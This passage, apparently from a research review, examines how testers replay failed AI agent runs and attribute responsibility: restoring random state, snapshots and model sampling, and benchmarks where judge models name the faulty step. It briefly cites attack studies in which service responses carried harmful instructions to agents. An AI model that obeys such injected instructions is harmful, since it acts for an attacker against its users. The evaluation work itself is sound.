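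To divide responsibility, Triantafyllou and colleagues begin with a measure by Chockler and Halpern. For each cause, the measure divides the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The agent's responsibility is the largest of these fractions. The assassin who would have tried again gets 1/2, while one who would have tried only once gets 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that an agent shouldn't be able to reduce its responsibility by being ready to repeat the offence. Their version leaves the agent's own contingency actions out of the total, so the assassin gets 1 in both cases. It also takes a weighted average over all the causes.

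Researchers tested the definitions on a card game in which two teams of two bid cards for prizes. The agents under study formed one team, and the other was part of the environment. For each deck size from four to eight cards per player, the researchers took 50 games that the agents had failed to win and searched for all causes involving at most four actions. Even in simple games, the failure to win had many causes. In one five-round draw, they found 19 combinations of causes, alternative actions and contingencies. As they used more of this information to weight responsibility, most of it shifted from one agent to the other.

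With six cards each, the agents took 12 actions per game. In at least half of these games, two or more of the actions that Halpern's modified definition counted as parts of causes would be contingencies under the new definition's rule about information states. The but-for test counted three or more such actions in at least half of the games. Correcting for the failures that the two stories illustrate changed the agents' combined degrees of responsibility by a maximum of between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the measure. The choice of definition therefore matters, but these results don't show that the new definition is better, because the correction assumes the rules that the new definition satisfies, and the study didn't compare the results with human judgments.

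The framework also treats the environment's random draws as fixed background and allows only agents' actions as causes. When the valve and the pump both flood the tank, no action by the agent would have prevented the flood, so the agent's responsibility is zero. Anyone who thinks the agent shares the blame would need a model in which the pump failure can also be a cause.

The experiments also assume that the investigator knows all the random draws. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) examines what happens when the investigator does not. It uses three card games to test a search method that looks for causes without trying every combination. When the draws were known, the method found the exact responsibilities in almost every run. For one version of euchre, it needed at most 420,000 simulated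 steps, while an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion.

Triantafyllou and Radanovic then hid the draws. A record of a card game shows what the opponents played, but not what they would have played if the agents had chosen other cards. The researchers used the Gumbel-max mechanism to sample ten sets of draws consistent with each game, calculated each agent's responsibility under each set, and averaged the results. In more than 75 per cent of runs, neither agent's estimated responsibility was off by more than 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the estimates were still inexact even when the search had enough steps to solve most of the sampled games exactly, and the researchers conclude that unlimited computing power would not remove the error.

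In the tank example, after a flood in the first step with the valve open, the agent's responsibility equals 1 for 73 per cent of the possible sets of draws and 0 for the rest. The average therefore approaches 0.73 as the tester takes more samples. But the agent's responsibility in the actual run was either 1 or 0, so an estimate of 0.73 is wrong by 0.27 or 0.73, and more samples don't remove that error.

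## What must be restored before a failed run can be replayed?

Most simulators get their random draws from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number, the **seed**, into a long fixed sequence of numbers. A tester who has saved the generator's position in that sequence can skip the hardest of Pearl's three steps, inferring the draws of the failed run. The tester can return to an earlier point in the run, change one thing and continue with the same draws. But everything else that affects the run must also be restored, and software stores this state in many places.

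### The parts of a run

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) distinguish the state of the environment, the state of the running program and the history the agent can see. When the agent is a language model, its sampling is a fourth part to restore, because the model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution.

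| Part | Examples | What can happen if it differs in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state | Files, databases, positions of objects | The agent acts on a different world |
| Process state | Position in the random sequence, open files and connections | The same action has a different result |
| Visible history | Instructions, earlier messages, tool outputs | The agent decides on different evidence |
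| The agent's sampling | Model version, settings, random choice of words | The agent decides differently on the same evidence |

The first two parts form the **executable state**, which can stay the same while the visible history changes. For example, when a long run no longer fits into a model's input, the software around the model may replace earlier messages with a summary, but the files the agent wrote are still there. In *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, the Accio Team (2026) therefore records the executable state and the visible history separately. It also saves the exact tokens (numbered fragments of words) that the model received and produced, because converting tokens to text and back can change them.

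### Exact replay and replay with fresh draws

A replay is **exact** if the restored run, given the same actions and random draws, is identical to the original. It is **equal in distribution** if, with new random draws, restored runs produce each result as often as continuations of the original would.

Equality in distribution is enough for claims about how often something happens. To test whether a misleading message makes an agent more likely to delete a file, a tester can continue the run many times with the message and many times without it, then compare the deletion rates. The claim that the message caused the deletion in one particular run requires exact replay, because it depends on that run's random draws.

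Even a saved position in the random sequence may not be enough once the tester changes something. Suppose the tank's simulator takes the next number from the sequence whenever it needs a draw. The pump fails if its number is below 0.1, and an open valve floods the tank if its number is below 0.3. The next three numbers are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.6. In the original run, the valve is open in the first step and shut in the second:

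| Number | Use in the original run | Use if the valve is shut throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Pump, step 1: holds | Pump, step 1: holds |
| 0.05 | Valve, step 1: floods the tank | Pump, step 2: fails |
| 0.6 | Pump, step 2: holds | Not yet used |

The pump held in the second step of the original run. It failed in the replay only because it received the valve's random number, which makes it look as if the tank would have flooded in that step anyway. Giving the pump and the valve separate random sequences solves the problem. Comparing an unchanged replay with the original wouldn't reveal it, because the numbers go to the wrong component only after the change.

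### Identical snapshots, different runs

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether snapshots with identical contents lead to identical runs. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark environment in which tool calls can fail at random, and wrote their own software to save and restore its state. A fixed program supplied with the right answers replaced the agent and retried failed calls, so the test involved no language model. They compared snapshots by their hashes, short fingerprints calculated from the contents.

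With tool failures switched off, restored copies matched in all 108 distinct states the researchers tried. The hashes also revealed all 45 deliberate changes to single fields.

They then switched tool failures on for 24 states, which differed in subject, task size and progress through the task. Each restored copy ran in a new process with the same seed as the live run. The table shows in how many of the 24 states the runs differed:

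| Comparison | 5% of tool calls fail | 20% of tool calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Restored copy with the live run | 9 | 20 |
| The same, with the random position also restored | 0 | 0 |
| Two complete runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Final grades, in any comparison | 0 | 0 |

The snapshots omitted the position in the random sequence, so each copy started the sequence again from the beginning, while the live run had already used part of it. All five copies agreed with one another because they restarted at the same point. Unrelated draws would have differed from the live run about as often, roughly 11 and 20 times out of 24.

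Setting no seed made the fault easier to notice, because the copies then disagreed with each other in 17 and 22 of the 24 states. Sharing a seed hid the fault and also removed the variation a tester needs to estimate rates, since five copies that produce the same run provide only one sample.

The program retried until it succeeded, so a tester who compared only the final grades would have found perfect agreement. A language model might instead give up or try another tool after a failed call, which could change the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether it would.

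Saving the random position removed every divergence for this program, but this doesn't prove the snapshots were complete. The same researchers found a different fault in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When they copied a saved database back into place, the running software kept using a version in memory. No error appeared, and they noticed the fault only because they compared the restored state with the saved one.

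The Accio Team's software routinely makes a similar comparison. It restores a snapshot, repeats the earlier actions or resumes a saved session, then rejects the replay if the fingerprints of the relevant state or the conditions the grader requires don't match. This catches missing files and changed databases, but it can't detect differences in state that the fingerprint leaves out. For example, AgentCE-Bench snapshots without the random position would still have matched their own hashes.

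Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a weaker check in a study by Min and colleagues, who rebuilt states by repeating the earlier commands. Min and colleagues hashed the commands but not the resulting state, so the hash couldn't show whether the same commands had led to the same state.

### How much has to match?

The number of usable replays depends on what the tester compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed all 71 failed runs in a collection of AppWorld runs by the language model GPT-4o. They executed the recorded code again without calling the model. One method used the declared settings, including the seed, and the other also reset the random generator before every interaction. They tried each method twice and counted a run only if it matched both times:

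| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator also reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the difference in the first row came from messages that contained the expiry times of login tokens. In 24 of 25 such cases, the final databases and verdicts still matched. Rejecting these replays is probably too strict when a tester only reruns recorded code. With a live agent, the text could matter because the agent might react to it.

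In four cases, replaying with the declared settings produced the right printed output and verdict but left different data in the phone app's database, including different password-reset codes. Comparing verdicts alone would have missed these differences.

Even the strictest comparison failed to detect some differences. In one run that passed it under both methods, the agent had logged in 20 times. Resetting the generator produced the same login token each time, as in the original run, but the declared settings produced 20 different tokens. Comparing the printed output couldn't reveal this difference because the original run had printed only the first token. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. With 20 different tokens, the first still worked, and the program changed a playlist. With a single token, logging out had cancelled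 it, so both reading and writing failed.

In the same run, requesting a password reset gave the same reply under both methods but left different data in the databases. Setting the random number generator to the same position just before the request removed the difference. Liu and Lu don't recommend resetting the generator before every interaction as a general solution. Doing so would reuse the same random numbers each time, so replaying a run that originally had 20 different tokens would produce the same token every time.

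### Timers and contacts

Physics simulators also have hidden state. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka et al., 2026) describes Interphyre, a set of two-dimensional puzzles in which an agent places objects to achieve a goal, such as getting a ball into a basket. Its snapshots contain positions, velocities, current contacts and timers for how long objects have been touching. The timers are necessary because many puzzles require sustained contact. If a ball must touch the ground for three seconds and the tester saves the state after 2.9, restoring a snapshot without the timer would restart the count from zero.

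Chandra and colleagues use these snapshots to compare runs that are identical up to the moment of a change. In one catapult puzzle, the ball reaches the basket by bouncing off a black ball. Removing the black ball in mid-flight makes the run fail, while shrinking the red ball that the agent placed makes no difference. In another version, the ball flies straight into the basket and the results are reversed. Averaging over both versions would hide which change mattered in each run.

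Some physics engines can't restore a saved state exactly. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that restored runs in PhysX, an engine behind several robot benchmarks, drift from the original by millimetres to centimetres once objects touch. They therefore rebuild the scene from its seed and repeat the recorded motor commands from the first step. For one benchmark, they must also restore how far the robot had been told to open its gripper, a value outside the physics engine that determines whether the run counts as a success.

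Zhou and colleagues' replays showed that the simulator caused some failures that the benchmark had counted against the robot's control program. The program would put a can in a basket, the PhysX engine would report an overlap of about two centimetres with a wall that the can wasn't touching, and the engine would throw the can out. The researchers replayed such runs with a limit on how fast the engine could push the affected object away, starting 0.1 seconds before the fault. Across five tasks, 21 of 40 failures became successes. However, 10 of 19 successful runs with the same kind of fault became failures, in some cases because the ejected object had originally landed back in its container by chance.

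Everything before the change matched the recording bit for bit, and the same limit changed no outcome in 133 runs without the fault. This is strong evidence that the engine's response decided those outcomes. But the motor commands stayed as recorded, so the replays don't show how the control program would have reacted to an object that stayed in place.

### Changing only what the agent sees

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's main proposal concerns claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. People often base such claims on transcripts, which can show that two things occurred together but not that one caused the other. In one set of attacks on agents, responses from online services carried the harmful instructions in 84.6 per cent of the classified tasks and 84.9 per cent of the unsafe runs. The high share among unsafe runs therefore does not show that agents are especially vulnerable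 to this route.

They propose restoring the executable state at a chosen step, changing only the history that the agent sees, and letting the same agent continue. They describe four kinds of change:

- **Healed history:** correct the errors in the history, or replace it with an error-free one.
- **Provenance swap:** keep the text identical but attribute it to a different source, such as the user instead of the agent itself.
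- **Placebo history:** substitute harmless text of the same length, to test whether length alone explains the failure.
- **Counterfactual injection:** insert an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

Earlier experiments show that such changes can have large effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from the user, a tool or a memory. The model then corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The tasks were short mathematics and logic problems with no external environment to restore.

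In an environment with files or databases, healing the history without restoring the environment can create a misleading comparison. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake and later fails because the file is missing. If the tester edits the deletion out of the history but doesn't restore the file, the agent will look for a file that its history implies is there. No normal run would produce this situation. If the agent fails again, the cause may be the missing file or the contradiction, so the result doesn't show that the mistake was harmless.

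When the environment is held fixed, the comparison measures only the effect of what the agent reads. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the tester has to start before the deletion or repair both the history and the file. Damage to the environment can have a large effect. In another study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when the code was reset to a correct version before each one, but only 36.5 per cent when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

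Pakhomov and Nijkamp also want researchers to publish a **replay certificate**, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original or with a separately executed reference. For claims that need exact replay, the tester compares an unedited restored run with the live one, using the same random draws. For claims about rates, the tester repeats both runs and checks that the results agree within a margin set in advance. Without this step, researchers can still fairly compare two versions of the history by starting both from the same restored copy, but the original run may never have been in that state.

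They found no such certificate in the agent studies they examined. Their own proposal is also untested, since they designed an experiment with eight versions of the history but haven't run it. Their random-sequence test supports checking replays, but it doesn't support any particular explanation of why language-model agents fail.

### When the model runs on somebody else's computers

Restoring the environment doesn't make a language model repeat its choices. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests, with the same seed, to a model hosted by another company. They could compare four pairs of replies, and none matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched exactly. The sample is small, and the hosting service may have ignored the seed without reporting it.

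Setting the model's **temperature** to zero, so that it always chooses the most probable next token, doesn't guarantee the same output on every run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite studies in which outputs still varied between runs and depended on the hardware and on how many requests the computer processed together. Small rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses, and all later text may then differ. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, points out that hosted models also change over time, so repeating a request a month later is a new experiment.

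One solution is to save the model's replies and return them during the replay. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems of several cooperating agents. The software restarts the system and intercepts each request to a model or tool. If the request matches the recording, the software returns the saved result. If not, the replay stops. The models and tools run live from the step the tester wants to change.

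In a test on 536 failed web tasks with the temperature at zero, running a task again from the start reproduced the same failure 68 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent when the earlier replies came from the recording. The failure recurred in all three attempts for 41 per cent of the failures when tasks were run from the start, and for 52 per cent when the recorded replies were used. So even with the same recorded beginning, about a fifth of the continuations didn't end in the same failure. If a failure disappears after a tester changes something, that may be chance, so the tester needs repeated continuations without the change for comparison.

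Returning a saved reply doesn't repeat the original action's effects. If an agent added an item to a shopping basket, the replay can return the confirmation while the basket stays empty. Luan and colleagues therefore guarantee replay of the recorded part only if the tester resets, isolates or restores the relevant external state, and the rest of the software behaves deterministically.

### When a language model is the environment

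In some tests, another language model plays the customer or simulates part of the world, so the environment's randomness includes that model's choice of words. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) save the conversation, the internal states of the agent and the simulated customer, the tools' database and a random seed. They then return to a promising point, change the customer's message and continue. Their aim is to find more failures with fewer tokens, which doesn't require exact replay. A saved seed would be enough for attributing one particular failure only if the software also restored the position in the random sequence and the model reproduced its output from that position.

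Simulations with many such agents have more to save. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a tool for exploring policies in simulated populations. After every round, the tool saves each agent's prompt history, position, targets and messages, along with the environment's counters and attributes, so a tester can start a second version from any saved round. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, recommend keeping the model, prompt, policy, memory and seed fixed, where these apply, when a model plays a human role. They warn that a simulated person who always cooperates can make the tested agent look more reliable than it is.

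If a simulator only predicts what a terminal would print and stores nothing except the conversation, a file that nobody has opened has no fixed contents. Two continuations from the same snapshot may give it different contents, and neither contradicts the original run, in which the contents were never set. To hold the file constant while changing the agent's action, the tester needs a simulator that stores the file before anyone reads it.

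## Does a fuller record lead to better diagnoses of language-model agents?

Restoring an earlier state lets a tester check a diagnosis, but someone has to propose the diagnosis first. Developers can give the transcript of a failed run to another language model, the **judge**, and ask which step went wrong. They could help the judge by recording more of what each agent read and wrote, letting it replay parts of the run, or saving the files and databases the agents worked on. Evidence that one of these helps isn't evidence that the others do. For example, a judge may do much better with a longer transcript even if it needs no information from the environment beyond what a transcript can contain.

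### Naming the agent and the step

In failure-attribution benchmarks, the judge must identify the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which that agent made the decisive error. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) introduced this task. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems working on real-world questions. One hand-built system, Magentic-One, produced 58 of the runs. An algorithm assembled the other 126 systems, a new team for each question.

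In their definition, an error is decisive if correcting it and the later actions would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts identified these errors by reading the logs, without testing whether the corrections would have changed the outcome. The work took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before discussing them.

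Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of getting the answer from GPT-4o. The judge either read the whole log at once, or read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake until one step was left. These are the results when the judge also knew the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right agent, hand-built team | Right step, generated teams | Right step, hand-built team |
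|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 12% | 19% | 4% |
| Whole log at once | 54% | 55% | 13% | 5% |
| Step by step | 35% | 34% | 26% | 7% |
| Repeated halving | 44% | 52% | 24% | 7% |

Of the three methods, reading the whole log at once was the most accurate at identifying the responsible agent but the least accurate at identifying the step. The best method for identifying the step was right 14.2 per cent of the time, averaged over both kinds of team, with and without the correct answer. All three methods scored close to zero on the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

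### Better judges, same logs

Judges have since improved greatly on these logs. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted recent models directly. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52 per cent of the runs by generated teams, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39 per cent of those by the hand-built team. The test sets were small, apparently 63 and 28 runs, so each run by the hand-built team accounts for 3.6 percentage points.

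In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored 52.7 per cent on all 184 runs with a method that follows errors through the log. The same model scored 17.9 per cent when it read the whole log at once. The method first maps which steps used the results of earlier steps, then picks out steps that may have broken the task's requirements and traces where each error came from and what it affected. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films, another left *Demon Slayer* out when comparing two rankings, and the final answer was five films instead of six. The method correctly identified the comparison as the source of the error, because the retrieved table contained the film.

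A common mistake in diagnosing a failed run is to blame a step that comes too late. After an agent clicks the wrong link, its failed attempts to recover fill the log and look worse than the click. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, score how unusual each step looks inside a language model, then pass part of that score back to the earlier steps it used. With a model of only nine billion parameters, the method found the right step in 48 per cent of the runs by generated teams and 34 per cent of those by the hand-built team. It uses no labelled steps for training, although the researchers used some to choose its settings.

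None of these gains came from a fuller record. The Who&When logs contain little beyond what the agents wrote, so the rise from 14 per cent to around half is due to better models and methods. Some newer models may also have seen the labels in training, since the labels have been public since 2025. Zheng and colleagues found that even weak judges' internal activations contain more information than their answers show. A small model named the right step in at most 14 per cent of the runs by generated teams, but a simple classifier that read the model's activations found it in 48 per cent. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled runs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned where the labels tend to fall.

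Scores are even higher on Who&When Pro, a successor from July 2026. On 300 of its text runs, Deng and colleagues' method scored 80.3 per cent, compared with 69.7 per cent for the same model reading the whole log at once. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that the benchmark's creators made its 12,326 labels by replaying the start of a run and inserting one error, so they know where the error is without relying on an expert's opinion. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself, so the higher scores may not carry over to ordinary failures.

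### Hiding parts of the record

Developers can't recover information missing from a log by reading it more carefully. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, examined the Who&When runs and concluded that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of at least 21 per cent of the failures from the agents' outputs alone. The logs lack the exact prompts and messages each agent was responding to. If an agent uses a wrong number, the log may not show whether the agent misread the right number or was given the wrong one.

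Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with much fuller records. The runs come from Magentic-One, from a system that assembles a new team for each task, and from a single coding agent. For every step, the record contains everything the agent received and wrote, plus the logs of any tools it used. It also describes the system and includes its configuration and code.

Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent makes up a fact and a fact-checking agent fails to catch it. The decisive step is the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under the Who&When definition, it would be the step where the first agent made up the fact, because correcting that step would also have prevented the failure. Two benchmarks can therefore label the same failure differently.

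To measure the value of the record, Chen and colleagues kept the runs, the labels and the judge the same and hid parts of the text. The judge was GPT-4o, which could look up individual steps and knew the correct answer to the task or whether the code had passed its tests:

| What the judge could read | Right agent or component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and tool logs | 54% | 17% |
| The same, plus the description of the system | 56% | 19% |
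| The same, plus each agent's inputs, but no description | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

The full record raised the judge's step accuracy by 13 points, a relative increase of 76 per cent. The system description alone added 2 points and the inputs alone added 6, so accuracy rose most when the judge had both.

This is good evidence that more context helps a judge. A rule such as "always choose an early step" would score the same in every row, so shortcuts like that can't explain the difference. However, the three people who labelled the runs had also read the full records, so part of the gain may be closer agreement with people who saw the same text. Nobody checked by experiment that their labels were correct.

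The judge was still wrong about seven times in ten, but it did far better than guessing would. Most of these runs (175) have 25.1 candidate steps on average, according to *ReCast* (2026), so guessing on them would succeed slightly more than 4 per cent of the time. Comparing scores across papers is risky. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-4o read the whole log at once, without being given the correct answer, and found the right step in 23.1 per cent of the Magentic-One runs. The same model and method scored 5.8 per cent when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested them on half of those runs.

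Chen and colleagues added a description of the system and text the agents had read, but no saved files or databases. Their experiment therefore shows the value of a complete transcript, not of restoring the environment.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested separately which parts of a record a judge needs. They generated artificial runs in which one of nine components chooses a reference to the wrong database entry. Nothing looks wrong until a later step follows the reference and updates that entry, and a final check then reports the failure. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had to find the step where the wrong reference entered the run:

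| Record | Right step, lowest and highest of five models |
|---|---|
| Complete | 40–100% |
| Without tool data and changes of state | 81–100% |
| Without the list of what each reference points to | 9–66% |
| Without the components' decisions | 0% |
| Only tool data, changes of state, the final check and error messages | 0% |

Four of the five models did at least as well without the tool data and changes of state as with the complete record. In a related test, the models detected failed runs almost perfectly from the metadata that standard monitoring tools collect, but found the right step at most 0.5 per cent of the time.

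The design of the runs explains much of this pattern. Zhu and Pu made the faulty runs in pairs whose faults begin at different components but whose records are identical once the decisions are hidden, so no judge could tell the two apart without seeing the decisions. Because every fault was a bad decision, information about the environment's state could add little. If the fault had been in the environment, like the tank's broken pump, hiding the decisions might have mattered much less than hiding the state.

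Zhu and Pu told the judge models to abstain if the evidence fitted more than one origin. When a detailed record in the pairs fitted two origins equally well, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a single step every time, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5 per cent of cases. Telling the models to first rule out the alternatives helped the other three, but not DeepSeek or Qwen. A judge like these two would probably also name a single cause for the flooded tank, where the log supports only a probability.

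### Letting the judge replay the run

TraceElephant also includes the software to rerun each system. Chen and colleagues used it to let the judge test its diagnoses. The judge first reads the record and proposes up to three candidate steps and what should have happened at each. The software then replays the run up to a candidate step and changes the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected mistake. The judge checks whether the next three steps go as expected.

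With replay, step accuracy rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, or about six more correct answers in 220 runs. When the correct answer to the task was not provided, the gain was 1.5 points. Accuracy in naming the agent hardly changed. The improvement was similar across all three systems but too small to show reliably that replay helps.

The replays also stopped after three steps, so they couldn't show whether the change would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues chose a short window because random variation builds up in longer continuations, and because many of the failures came from problems in the system's design that one correction might not overcome. They don't describe a comparison in which the agent repeats the step without help, so a wrong suspicion could look right if the agent happened not to repeat its mistake.

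Other methods, including REFLECT and CausalFlow, also change a suspected step and run the agent again. REFLECT, CausalFlow and TraceElephant all lack a replay certificate, as do the other studies that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined, so a weak result may reflect poor replays as much as the limits of the idea.

### Always naming the last step

A score for step accuracy is hard to interpret unless we know how well one could do without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, always naming the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time, which was better than every judge they tried.

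The rule works because of how the researchers assigned the labels. In most of these runs, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, often by handing the customer over to a human. No earlier step had made failure inevitable, so the researchers labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the end of the run.

Naagarajan and Streif also looked for real turning points. After each step of a failed run, they checked whether the remaining correct actions could still bring the database to the intended final state. Only 66 of 596 failures contained a step after which this was impossible. On 38 failures with such a step, the best position rule scored 44.2 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent for random guessing. (Guessing does this well because many of the runs have only a few steps.)

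The share of failures with a turning point varied widely. It was 87 per cent for one set of telecom support tasks. For a coding agent, it was 8 per cent if the test was whether the correct repair would still make the code work, and 52 per cent if the test was whether the original patch would still apply. In many failed runs, which step counts as decisive may therefore depend only on a labelling convention.

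Position rules do much worse on Who&When. Always naming the last step is right in 12 per cent of the hand-built team's runs, which is still better than any of the three original methods on those runs. Always naming the first step is right in 16 per cent of the generated teams' runs. Naagarajan and Streif checked ten published results and found that six were clearly better than the best position rule, so reading the log does help some judges.

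### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, evaluate diagnoses without labels. They count a diagnosis as good if acting on it makes the agent succeed. They cite the range of 67 to 96 per cent as if it applied to existing benchmarks in general, although it comes from Naagarajan and Streif's own three sets.

The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock levels. The environment is deterministic. The judge reads the whole transcript of a failed run, knows that it failed but not why, and names one step and one replacement action. The test then proceeds as follows:

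1. The software repeats the recorded actions up to the chosen step and checks that every observation matches the original exactly.
2. It carries out the judge's action in place of the agent's.
3. The same agent continues by itself, five times.
4. As a placebo, the software repeats the procedure with the agent's original action at that step.

The score is the success rate after the judge's correction minus the success rate after the placebo. The software removes free-text explanations from the replacement action and shortens other text, so that the judge can't simply send the agent instructions.

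The placebo is necessary because failed runs often succeed when rerun without any change. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded, even though they had selected failures that tended to recur. If the replay starts before the mistake, the agent may not make it again.

The researchers tested 13 models on 62 failures. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the results don't reliably rank the models. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's score rose to +47.4 when the researchers raised its setting. There were five failures that no model repaired, perhaps because some runs contained several independent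 mistakes.

Always correcting the last step was a poor strategy here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose which step to correct and +28.1 when it had to correct the last one.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. Nine models each corrected the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one after the placebo. Three models went back nine steps and made the agent look up an order, and it then succeeded one to three times. Another model changed a refund one step before the email. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times with its original refund.

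A repair can succeed somewhere other than where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making it read the policy would save the run, and so would correcting the payment. Their score accepts either repair, because an operator mainly wants to know what would have worked. Somebody who wants to know why the agent went wrong would still have to choose between the two steps.

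Replay doesn't help the judges in this test, because they give one answer from the transcript and never see its effect. The results do show how much a judge can do with a transcript alone. Some tasks included images, such as photographed forms and handwritten labels. Two of the judge models could read only text and saw a placeholder instead, yet they did about as well on these tasks as the average judge. In about half of the failures on these tasks, the agent had never opened an image, so the judge only had to tell it to look.

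Canale and Soulis also had four of the models supervise the same failing runs live. The supervisors could see only what had happened so far, didn't know whether the run would fail, and could replace one irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol did clearly worse live (+30.6) than after reading the finished transcript (+45.2). The other three models showed no clear difference. Seeing the rest of the run and knowing that it had failed may therefore help some judges much more than others.

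### When the transcript isn't enough

Naagarajan and Streif needed the environment's state to find out whether a task was still possible, and Canale and Soulis needed it to test a correction. Both teams used the state to check a diagnosis and did not give it to the judge. Neither team needed a snapshot of every step, because they could rebuild the state by repeating the recorded actions from a known start. This works only if the environment responds the same way each time.

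Coding agents provide the clearest evidence that the state of the environment can cause failures. *ChainSWE* (2026) is the benchmark behind the earlier comparison between code reset to a correct version and code with the agents' own earlier changes, in which they fixed far fewer bugs. The agents had to fix a series of related bugs in the same code. Their success rate on individual bugs fell by up to 70 per cent towards the end of the longest series. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 48 per cent of the later failures were attributable to the inherited code. (A small share of the failures may be unavoidable, because some later tests depend on requirements that the earlier bug reports never mentioned.)

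The condition of the code made a large difference to how well the agents fixed bugs, and giving them the history of their earlier fixes helped only slightly. But this experiment didn't test how well a judge explains the agents' failures. A judge with a complete transcript of the earlier changes might still work out what had gone wrong.

It is therefore still unknown whether a judge needs the environment's state. Researchers could test this by giving the same judges the same complete transcripts, letting half of them also inspect the saved files and databases, and scoring their corrections against a placebo, but none of these studies did so. The test would also need some failures that begin in the environment, comparable to a pump that breaks without leaving a trace in the log. Canale and Soulis's shop has no such failures because it always works as designed. A program that knows the right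 actions completes every task in it, so every failure is the agent's own.

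## When is a purely predictive simulator enough?

Explaining one failed run is only part of safety testing. Before releasing an agent, developers mostly want to know how often it causes harm, in which situations, and whether a change to the agent helps. The answers depend on the agent's **policy**, the rule by which it chooses actions. Developers can get these answers from a simulator that only predicts, which is a good reason to doubt that testers need detailed records.

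### Comparing two policies

Suppose one agent opens the tank's valve in the first step and then keeps it shut, while a corrected version never opens it:

| Agent | Chance of a flood within three steps |
|---|---|
| Original | 1 − 0.63 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.490 |
| Corrected | 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.271 |

The correction prevents about 22 floods per hundred runs. The two-state simulator gives these numbers exactly, and the four-state version can't improve on them. If the environment is too complicated for an exact calculation, the tester can run each agent a thousand times and count the floods. The 22-point difference would then have a standard error of about two points, and the tester would need to record only whether each run flooded.

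Forward probabilities also show where harm becomes likely. If an agent always opens the valve, the chance that a dry tank floods within n steps is 0.37 plus 0.63 times the chance that it floods within n − 1 steps. This gives 0.37, 0.60 and 0.75 for one, two and three steps. The same kind of calculation can find "danger zones", states that are likely to lead to bad outcomes, which Rosas and colleagues suggest finding with retrodictive models. Retrodiction shows which states usually came before the harm, so it will usually miss a very dangerous state that the agent seldom visits.

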